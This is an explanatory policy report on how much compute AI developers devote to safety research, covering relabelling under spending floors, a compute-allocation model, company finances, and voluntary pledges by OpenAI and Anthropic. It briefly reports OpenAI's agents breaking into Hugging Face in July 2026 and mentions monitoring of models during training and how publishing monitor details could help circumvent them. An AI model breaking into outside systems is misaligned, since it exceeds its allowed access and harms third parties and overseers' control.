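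Scores would be a poor basis for a spending rule in any case, because a genuine safety project that fails would earn no credit. Exploratory research fails most often, and companies already have the least reason to fund it.

### Relabelling and additional spending

Suppose the law requires a safety share of 15%, and a company uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute for safety. It could move 9 units from capability research to new safety experiments. It could also take 9 units of reliability testing that it was going to do anyway and relabel them as safety research. The company would report 15% in both cases.

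A company can also comply without relabelling anything and still do little extra safety research. If the rule makes it raise its safety spending from 6 units to 15, but it had already planned to reach 12, only 3 of the 9 new units are additional, meaning they would not have been spent without the rule. Even an auditor who could classify every experiment perfectly would not know how much spending was additional, because that depends on what the company would have done otherwise. Budgets from before the rule would help, though companies that expected the rule could have set their planned safety spending low.

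Tax authorities have dealt with relabelling for decades, because many countries give tax breaks for R&D. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme that resembles a spending floor. Firms could qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15% instead of 25% if they spent a high enough share of their sales on R&D. From 2008 the minimum share was 6% for firms with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those between 50 and 200 million, and 3% for larger firms.

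The economists examined tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Many firms reported R&D just above the threshold for their size, and firms did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms showed no clear clustering before 2008, when they already paid low tax rates. After a reform removed their special rates, they clustered at 3% too.

Only some of the reported R&D was real research. Chinese accounts list R&D under administrative expenses, along with items such as office equipment and business travel, so firms could easily relabel these other costs as R&D. Other administrative expenses dropped sharply just at the thresholds. At large firms they fell by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the 3% that firms needed to report as R&D. Firms may have actually cut some of these costs, but most of the economists' estimates hardly changed when they assumed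 that a quarter of the drop was genuine.

Using a model fitted to these patterns, Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D on average. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3% at the ninetieth. The programme also raised real R&D by 16.4% at the median participating firm.

Estimates of how much of the *growth* in reported R&D was relabelling are less settled. A column on the research at VoxEU, an economics website, gives about 30%. The published article suggests a higher figure for participating firms. A firm that reports 100 units of R&D, with average relabelling and the median rise in real research, actually spends 75.8 units, up from 65.1. If it relabelled nothing before, its reported R&D has grown by 34.9 units, of which 24.2, or 69%, are relabelled. This calculation is rough because it relies on that assumption and combines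 an average with a median.

In the economists' model, overstating R&D by a little costs a company little, but the cost rises quickly as the overstatement grows. If the same is true of AI, a company spending 6% on safety could probably meet a floor of 8% through relabelling alone, but would find it much harder to reach a third that way. Relabelling also increased with the size of the reward. In a simulation with the threshold set at 6% of sales, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. Heavy fines for missing a safety floor might likewise produce both more safety research and more relabelling.

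AI regulators would have the advantage of dealing with few companies. Chen and colleagues found that when relabelling is common, a threshold can stimulate real R&D more cheaply than an ordinary tax credit, because inspectors can concentrate on fewer firms. But classifying the spending would be harder for AI regulators. Chinese inspectors were looking for travel and office costs among research expenses, while AI auditors would be trying to work out the purpose of genuine research.

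### Publish whatever the safety compute produces

The AI Futures Project proposes a rule that would avoid most of the need to judge which research counts as safety. Developers would have to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the results, or donate the compute to outside safety non-profits. A company that used this compute for capability research would give its discoveries to competitors, so it would have a reason to do that research with its other compute. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

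Requiring companies to publish the research they count as safety spending does not always stop them from counting capability research. Suppose a capability experiment costs 10 and would be worth 30 to a company if it kept the result secret, but only 5 if rivals could copy it. The company would not normally run the experiment and publish the result. But under a spending floor it has to use the compute for something publishable, so if the best safety experiment is worth only 2 to the company, it will prefer the capability experiment. Publication removes the temptation completely only if sharing the result helps rivals so much that the company ends up no better off.

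The proposal allows for this by starting with a floor of about 5% of compute, which the AI Futures Project considers small enough to be acceptable even if companies in effect used all of it for capability. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the compute seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to perhaps 25%. In its projections, the group assumes that safety research at the 25% level would still advance capability as much as an extra 5% of compute for capability research would.

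Publication also does little to prevent relabelling. A company could fill its quota with routine tests that it would have run anyway and doesn't mind showing to rivals. Publication would at least let outside researchers point out that the work was dull or old, which they can't do from a percentage in an annual report.

The main drawback of requiring publication is that some of the research would become less relevant. If a company had to publish all its code, it would avoid using its best models and methods in safety experiments so as not to reveal them. Its researchers might then study deception in a simpler system and never learn whether the findings apply to the model that millions of people use. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests publishing all results but exempting some code in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let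 them withhold more in individual cases. The auditors would have full access to the records and would be told to make sure that the company published any capability progress.

These exceptions bring back part of the original problem, because an auditor who approves a redaction has to judge whether the hidden part would help the company build a more capable model. A publication requirement would also suit some of the earlier hard cases poorly. Publishing the details of a defence against theft would help thieves, and publishing how a monitor works could help people get around it. If this work had to be public to count, companies would have a reason to put their safety compute into other projects.

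### Auditors who judge the content

The AI Futures Project considers another approach about as good as its own. A company could keep its research secret, but outside auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its frontier models. Regulators would then adjust the floor, for instance by not counting the share of safety compute that in effect went to capability research. If auditors judged that share to be a fifth, a regulator who wanted 20% of compute to go to safety would set the floor at 25%.

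Researchers could then study the company's newest models without revealing anything, and work on theft protection could count as safety spending. But the auditors would have to estimate the value of ideas that the company understands better than they do, and the company would benefit from a low estimate. The auditors would need enough access to question researchers and read internal plans, and enough technical skill to recognise a capability advance in a project labelled as safety.

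A poor estimate of how much safety research advances capability would distort the accounts and could also mislead a regulator deciding what share of compute to reserve for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, but only if that research does not also advance capability. If it does, the size of the spillover changes how much the regulator gives up at each share and which shares are feasible.

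Regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring publication wherever it does no harm and sending only the remaining projects to auditors. A company would then have to give a specific reason for keeping a safety project secret, and the auditors could spend their time on the few projects that are hard to classify as safety or capability work.

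## What would an equal split cost, and who would pay?

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as safety research, a company still has to find the compute for it. It can take compute from capability research or from serving customers, or it can buy more at its investors' expense. The table shows how each choice would change the invented company's use of compute, which is now 50 units for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for serving customers.

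| Target for safety | Source of the extra compute | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of research | Capability research | 36.7 | 18.3 | 45 |
| A third of research | Customers | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A third of research | New purchases | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| One to one | Capability research | 27.5 | 27.5 | 45 |
| One to one | Customers | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| One to one | New purchases | 50 | 50 | 45 |

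If the extra compute for safety comes from serving customers instead of from capability research, safety needs 25 units rather than 18.3 to reach a third of research compute, because capability research keeps all its compute and total research grows. Reaching a one-to-one split this way would leave no compute for serving customers, so a company that depends on customer revenue could not rely on this source alone.

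Buying new compute for safety would raise the company's compute bill by 20% to reach a one-third share, or by 45% to reach an equal split. For Anthropic, the earlier estimates of its research spending and safety share imply about $2.4 billion or $5.2 billion more compute in the first half of 2026, which is 15% or 32% of its revenue in that period. thezvi reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it had the money. But chips are harder to get at short notice. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and customers already want more than it can supply. For the first year or so, most of the compute for a new safety commitment would therefore have to be taken from capability research or from serving customers.

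### How much slower would research get?

In the November 2026 working paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University works out which of these two sources costs less. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output.

The company in Gan's model starts with the same split as the invented one. At full speed its takeoff period, from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, lasts 18 months, as in his race model. Its capability advances at the pace

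*φ* × √(*xK*),

where *K* is the company's total compute, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and *φ* measures how much its current models speed up that research. The square root means that compute has diminishing returns, with an elasticity of one half: a 1% cut in research compute slows research by about half a percent.

If the compute for the one-third target comes out of capability research, that research falls from 50 units to 36.7. The pace falls by about 14%, to √(36.7/50) of what it was. At one to one, capability research loses 45% of its compute, leaving 27.5 units, but the pace falls by only about 26%.

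The delay is smaller than these percentages suggest, because total compute in the model doubles every six months, so a slower company has more chips when it reaches the later stages. Under Gan's equations, the takeoff period ends 1.8 months late for one third and 3.5 months late for an equal split. If compute did not grow, the delays would be 3 and 6.3 months.

Even an equal split would give developers much less extra time than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his September essay, in which he argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

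The elasticity of one half is an assumption. If research slowed in proportion to its compute, an equal split would cut the pace of research by 45%. With an elasticity of 0.3, the cut would be only 16%.

### Why the value of finishing decides who should pay

In Gan's model, each step up in capability adds danger, however long the step takes, and so does each month that a model of a given strength is in use. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both dangers. Half of the normal rate of learning comes from studying deployed models and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising safety compute 5.5-fold, from 5 units to 27.5, therefore speeds up learning by only about two thirds.

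Moving a unit of compute to safety research adds the same amount of safety research whether it comes from capability research or from customers, but taking it from capability research also slows capability growth. This gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives, but it also exposes the public to the present models for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra time matters more, so a unit taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, the longer exposure would matter more, and taking compute from customers would remove more danger.

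The other side of the comparison is what customers lose. If the compute for safety comes from their share, they get less during the takeoff period. If it comes from capability research, they keep their compute but get each better model later. They also wait longer for the end of the takeoff period, when the company no longer needs compute for capability research and can use it to serve them. Gan uses "the value of finishing" to mean the extra services customers would get if the takeoff period ended a month sooner.

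This value depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, their share jumps to 95% when the research ends. Delay then means a large loss of services, and taking compute from customers removes about a third more danger per unit of lost services than slowing research does. But data centres built for training might not suit customers, according to Anthropic's prospectus. If customers stay at 45%, delay deprives them only of the better models, and slowing capability research removes more danger per unit of lost services, by a similar margin. The two options are equal at 63.5%. If customers could use more than that share of compute after the takeoff period, the compute for extra safety should come from them; if they could use less, some should come from capability research as well.

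That threshold applies to a modest increase in safety, and it rises as customers give up more compute. Once customers are down to about 22 of the 100 units, taking the next unit from capability research is cheaper, even if customers could use all the compute freed at the end. Raising safety to a third entirely at customers' expense would leave them 25 units, just above that point. Reaching one to one the same way would leave them well below it, so the compute should come from both customers and capability research, for example leaving 39 units each for capability and safety and 22 for customers.

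The answer also depends on how much of the company's compute already goes to capability research. If that share is above 64%, each unit cut from it delays progress less, and the compute for safety should come from there regardless of what customers can use later. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes that the company should get compute for extra safety work by slowing capability work. But the rest of the spending includes more than capability research, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

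### What the money would buy

The risks in the model come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which supposes that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of people irreversibly losing control of AI, and that close regulation could cut this to around 40%. Gan treats 40% as the risk with a 12-month pause and uses it to set how effective safety research is in the model. He repeats the calculation with a starting risk of 25%. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, so the results show what follows from the assumptions and are not forecasts.

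In the baseline, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. If the company spreads its safety spending evenly over the period, safety gets 14.8% of all compute and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it concentrates the spending early, the probability falls to 51%, and customers give up the same amount of service. When the starting probability is 25%, early spending lowers it to 14%.

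The early plan starts by putting more than a third of all compute into safety research, then returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Spending early helps because knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger at every later stage. Customers also lose less, since compute and model quality are still low and each unit of compute they give up would have been less useful to them.

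There are two reasons to doubt that a company should spend quite so early. First, the model doesn't include staffing, so it omits the shortage of experienced supervisors. Second, the AI Futures Project expects extra time to be worth more late in a takeoff, when smarter AI can help with the research. By Gan's calculation, that effect could reverse the result only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period.

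The two spending targets ask for much more safety compute than Gan's baseline. Putting the invented company's splits into his equations, and keeping them constant throughout, gives these results:

| Capability / safety / customers | Delay in finishing | Catastrophe probability, starting from 75% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.7 / 18.3 / 45 | 1.8 months | 47% | 12% |
| 27.5 / 27.5 / 45 | 3.5 months | 33% | 8% |
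| 50 / 25 / 25 | None | 46% | 12% |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | None | 29% | 7% |

The two ways of reaching a third reduce the risk almost equally. One uses 18 units for safety and the other 25, but the slowdown in the first makes up for the difference.

These large reductions depend on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes. In one variation, he makes it a quarter as productive and leaves the dangers unchanged. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is then 98%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 97%. The model covers a single company and represents rivals only through a 12-month limit on any delay. It measures services without prices, so it can't show who would lose money.

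### Models that arrive late

The company would lose revenue if its models reached customers later. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Moran. About half of that came in the third quarter, when revenue was 45% higher than in the second. If revenue kept growing at that rate and depended entirely on new models, a company running 1.8 months late would take in about 20% less at any given time than if it were on schedule, and one running 3.5 months late would take in 35% less. At the third quarter's level of revenue, those shortfalls would be $3.4 billion and $5.9 billion a quarter.

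This estimate probably overstates the loss if every company is late, because growth also comes from new customers and new data centres. If only one company is late, the estimate could be too low, since its customers can leave. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's 45% growth in the third quarter disappointing, and blames it partly on users liking its models less than OpenAI's. Still, growth at that rate suggests that a few months in second place need not ruin a company.

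### Chips the company has to pay for anyway

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Earlier totals were lower but covered different things. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a September draft that listed at least $518 billion with six partners, about 80% of which Anthropic must pay regardless of use or cannot cancel. Another widely reported figure, $807 billion, combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

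Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, even if its usage falls short of that, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Some deals are looser. CNA reports that Anthropic can cancel most of an agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, at 90 days' notice.

The terms in these reports set how much Anthropic pays, not how it uses the chips, so using a larger share of them for safety would not break the terms. But Anthropic needs revenue to pay for the chips. Paying half of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030 would take more than $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at about $67 billion a year. Anthropic can run safety experiments on chips it already has, but slower growth would make the payments hard to meet.

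### What shareholders expect

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company. The opening price valued it at about $2 trillion. By the close, the shares had fallen to just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, or 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. That price makes sense only if investors expect much more growth.

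Shareholders could lose far more from a change in expectations than from the cost of the compute. A 1% fall in the share price would cost them about $17.5 billion, over three times what enough compute for an equal split would have cost in the first half of the year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value Anthropic at a discount because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI.

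Investors would struggle to vote down a safety budget, because the seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Mint. Investors have more influence through what they charge for new capital, which Anthropic may need to meet its commitments. The Korea Times reports that Amodei hopes to borrow in future, and that investors were already worried about whether returns would justify the industry's spending on infrastructure. The founders' stakes, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, would also lose value if the shares fell.

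On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. A board that believes this will be very reluctant to give up 45% of the company's capability compute while its rivals give up none.

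### What compute can earn outside research

The AI Futures Project replies that a company can earn revenue by moving compute from capability research to serving its existing models to customers. Compute moved to safety research wouldn't earn that revenue. But a matching ratio doesn't set the size of the research budget. The invented company could meet a one-to-one ratio with 20 units for capability research and 20 for safety research, which would leave 60 for customers, a third more than now, but its research would be 37% slower.

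The extra sales could be valuable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute it used to serve paying customers, based on the accounts in Tom's Hardware. The next dollar of compute would earn less than this average, but even a much lower return would cover its cost.

Anthropic could already move compute from research to sales, and it has chosen not to. Gan infers that the company values a unit of research compute at more than customers would pay for it, partly because research keeps it ahead of its rivals. Customers buy current models because earlier research made them good, so a company that moved all its research compute to sales would soon have an outdated product.

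### If every company has to do it

A rule binding all the leading companies would remove much of their reason to hold on to research compute, because they would slow down together and stay in roughly the same order. The AI Futures Project adds that governments could not easily use a general compute rule to punish a company they disliked.

A one-to-one rule would slow some companies more than others. Suppose a rival of the invented company spends 44 units on capability research and 11 on safety. Splitting the same research budget equally would also leave it with 27.5 units for each, but its capability research would slow by 21%, compared with 26% for the invented company. The rule would help companies that already spend more on safety, so they have a reason to support it and the others have a reason to resist it.

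If the compute came from customers' share, a rule that applied to all companies would also pass much of the cost on to customers. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI output is just above one, so a 1% price rise reduces sales by slightly more than 1%. If the elasticity were 1.1 and all companies cut customers' compute from 45 units to 25, prices would rise by about 70% and revenue would fall by only about 5%. Companies would probably lose more over a few years, as customers found substitutes.

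This is good for the companies, and it explains why critics are suspicious when the companies ask to slow down together. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many safety concerns are sincere but warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing suspicious because the calls to slow down came as Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price. These concerns apply most to rules that companies write for themselves. A regulator could set the ratio and keep the market open to new competitors.

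### The lead over China

A US rule would not bind Chinese developers, and the American lead may be short. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that the best closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the open-weight models are Chinese. If one-to-one spending delayed American companies by 3.5 months over a takeoff period and their Chinese rivals did not slow down, the lead would almost disappear. Spending one third on safety instead would use up a little under half of the lead.

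The size of the lead is uncertain. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes a rival would need about a year to catch up. If so, even an equal split would use less than a third of the lead. Mozilla's estimate compares released models, so American companies may be further ahead with unreleased ones.

The AI Futures Project also argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of better American ones, a method called distillation, or steal American models and algorithms. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. If copying accounts for half of Chinese developers' progress, an American slowdown of 26% would slow them by 13%, and the American lead would shrink half as fast as it would if they worked independently.

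Nobody knows whether half is roughly right. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI developers training on Claude's answers. The estimate suggests that copying is common, but it does not show how much the copiers depend on copying or how many of them are Chinese.

Chinese developers also have their own reasons to spend on safety. ByteDance has set up a team for alignment and preparedness, according to Tom's Hardware. If Chinese developers spent the same share of their AI budgets on safety as American developers, the American lead would stay about the same, but the United States would need a way to verify their spending.

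## Have voluntary commitments worked?

Outsiders can't verify what American developers spend on safety, just as the United States would find it hard to verify what Chinese developers spend. OpenAI made the best-known promise to give safety a fixed amount of compute, but people familiar with the team that was supposed to receive it say the compute never came. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both moved staff to safety and security work, and OpenAI says it moved compute too. Almost all the evidence for these moves comes from the companies.

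### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the company's head of alignment, Jan Leike, that would try to solve within four years the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute". OpenAI said that, during those four years, it would give the effort 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet from Leike that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

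Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about six people familiar with the team's work all said it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI revised its compute budget every quarter, and the team's allocation was far below the promised amount. The team could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. The team published a paper in December 2023 about using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that a lack of compute held back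 its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. If so, the promise depended heavily on one executive's standing in the company. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would mean OpenAI never budgeted for the promise.

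These are anonymous accounts from one side of a bitter dispute. But Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources also had a reason to stay anonymous, because former employees who criticised OpenAI could have lost a lot of money. Their exit agreements allowed the company to take back shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing it.

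### What the 20% could have meant

One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year.

The words "secured to date" mattered even more, because they tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and its total triples every year, the rate at which Bengio and colleagues said investment in training the most advanced models was growing. The table shows how many units safety would get under four readings of the promise, with the share of that year's compute in brackets.

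| Reading of the promise | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) |
| 20% of the original compute, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) |
| 20% of the original compute, spread over four years | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) |

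On the second reading, the company keeps its word even though safety's share falls from 20% to about 2% two years later. Over the four years, safety gets 800 units on the first reading and 20 on each of the last two, a fortyfold difference.

Readers could easily have assumed the generous version of the pledge, which is the first row of the table. A headline about a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would suggest that version, but the company's words fit any of the other three. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", leaving out the company's phrase "to date".

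OpenAI promised to spend the compute on the *problem* of aligning superintelligence, and it expected "many teams to contribute", so closing the Superalignment team did not by itself break the promise. On the last reading, OpenAI could have claimed in May 2024 that it was still on schedule, and nobody could have proved otherwise until July 2027.

### What OpenAI has said since

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's criticism in a joint post, writing that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". According to Kahn, they emphasized testing the models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. That research strategy is defensible, but OpenAI had promised the compute for a different one.

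In August 2024 Altman posted on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. The original promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the new one is more generous in that respect. But it also counts all safety work, whereas the original was for superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI had described in 2023 as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If a company already used 12% of its compute for that existing work, a promise of 20% for superintelligence alignment would require another 20% of its compute, while a promise of 20% for all safety work would require only another 8%.

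### What moved in 2026

OpenAI's next large shift followed an accident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," it wrote in an August statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

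MIT Technology Review published an interview with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, on 30 September. According to a summary of the interview, *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), Chen said that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring.

If Chen meant 5% to 10% of all compute, the same shift at the invented company would move 5 to 10 units from capability research to safety, raising safety from 5 units to between 10 and 15. Safety's share of research compute would rise from 9% to between 18% and 27%. If he meant 5% to 10% of training compute, that share would rise to between 14% and 18%. But at OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20%, monitoring 25 units of work would take 5 units, so monitoring could use all of a shift of 5% of total compute.

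Brockman later said that OpenAI had redirected 25% of its production engineers to security around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. That is a large share, but of only one group of engineers, and he was talking about security in general, which includes work any company would need.

Anthropic said in August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Only part of that is safety work in the sense used here, since customers already pay for reliability and privacy.

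On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a larger set of changes in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, no security incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

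Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. Moving an engineer from capability to safety changes the matching ratio more than hiring a new safety researcher does, because it also shrinks the capability side. Another 100 people would be about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but they would almost double the 119 safety staff that Bloomberg's columnist counted in March, if she would have counted them all.

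The delay to pre-training may not change the safety share. The share rises if Anthropic uses the idle chips for safety experiments, but stays the same if it uses them for other capability research. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time.

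### What outsiders can check

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the personal technology blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training or will see the run begin in January. The one piece of evidence from before the essay is Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, which told investors that the company had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay at least a month before the essay appeared.

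| Company and date | What it says it changed | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Almost nothing without access to its training records |
| OpenAI, about August | 25% of production engineers moved to security | Job titles, roughly; Brockman gave no total |
| OpenAI, by September | 5% to 10% of compute moved to safety | Nothing without accounts that separate monitoring from research |
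| Anthropic, August | About 150 product engineers moved | Job titles, roughly |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training delayed by at least six weeks | The prospectus supports the delay, but not the exact dates |
| Anthropic, November | Dozens of technical staff moved, and over 100 more moving | Job titles, roughly |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models on hold | Whether a model is on sale, but not which finished models it is holding back |

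The last of these is the easiest for customers to see. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models but had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most capable ones. According to Tech Trenches, those updates came out on 9 November, and the pause applies to some newer models until Anthropic's safety classifiers improve.

Job titles are a weak check because an engineer can change projects without changing her title, or the reverse. A survey of online profiles like the one in March might detect a shift of 100 people at Anthropic, but it could not show what they worked on.

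### Why a company might keep its word, or not

OpenAI's Superalignment team had to compete with the rest of the company for chips every quarter, and other kinds of research have had the same problem since. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" after a Google model beat OpenAI's in independent tests. In February 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* reported that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Chen rejected this account and said that long-term research still received most of OpenAI's compute. Neither account is specifically about safety research, but a safety team would have to request compute under the same pressure.

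The accident may have had more effect than the promise. If Chen's figure is right, OpenAI moved at least a twentieth of its compute within about two months of the attack on Hugging Face, while the Superalignment team had spent ten months asking for chips. Warnings from staff also seem to have had less effect than the accident. Months before the attack, employees told executives, including Brockman, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its models during training, according to a New York Times report cited in the summary of Chen's interview. Spending that follows accidents comes too late to prevent the first one, and it could fade. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify, according to The Next Web.

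Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new exception covers a close race with a rival, when pausing would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

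The October prospectus supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, reads it as committing Anthropic to act alone only on outside evaluators. The November delay is evidence against the strictest version of that reading, since Anthropic held back a training run without waiting for anyone. But it fits a weaker version, in which the company acts alone when it would lose little of its lead. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Chen described a similar limit for OpenAI, saying it would not take itself far off the frontier.

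Anthropic has at least once accepted a six-week delay (1.4 months) without a law or an agreement requiring it. That is close to the 1.8 months by which a one-third safety share delays a company in Gan's model. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept such a delay again if a rival were ahead.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI's website. The timing makes it doubtful that this shows investors reward caution, because the shares were already recovering. They had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, an article in the Russian news magazine Profile.ru. The Associated Press figures imply that they closed at $91.88 on the last trading day before the essay, a gain of 24% in a few days. Tech Trenches adds that index funds had to buy the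 stock on 30 November because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding it to its global ones. Investors had also known about a delay since October. The rise shows only that the essay did not set off a panic large enough to outweigh everything else that day.

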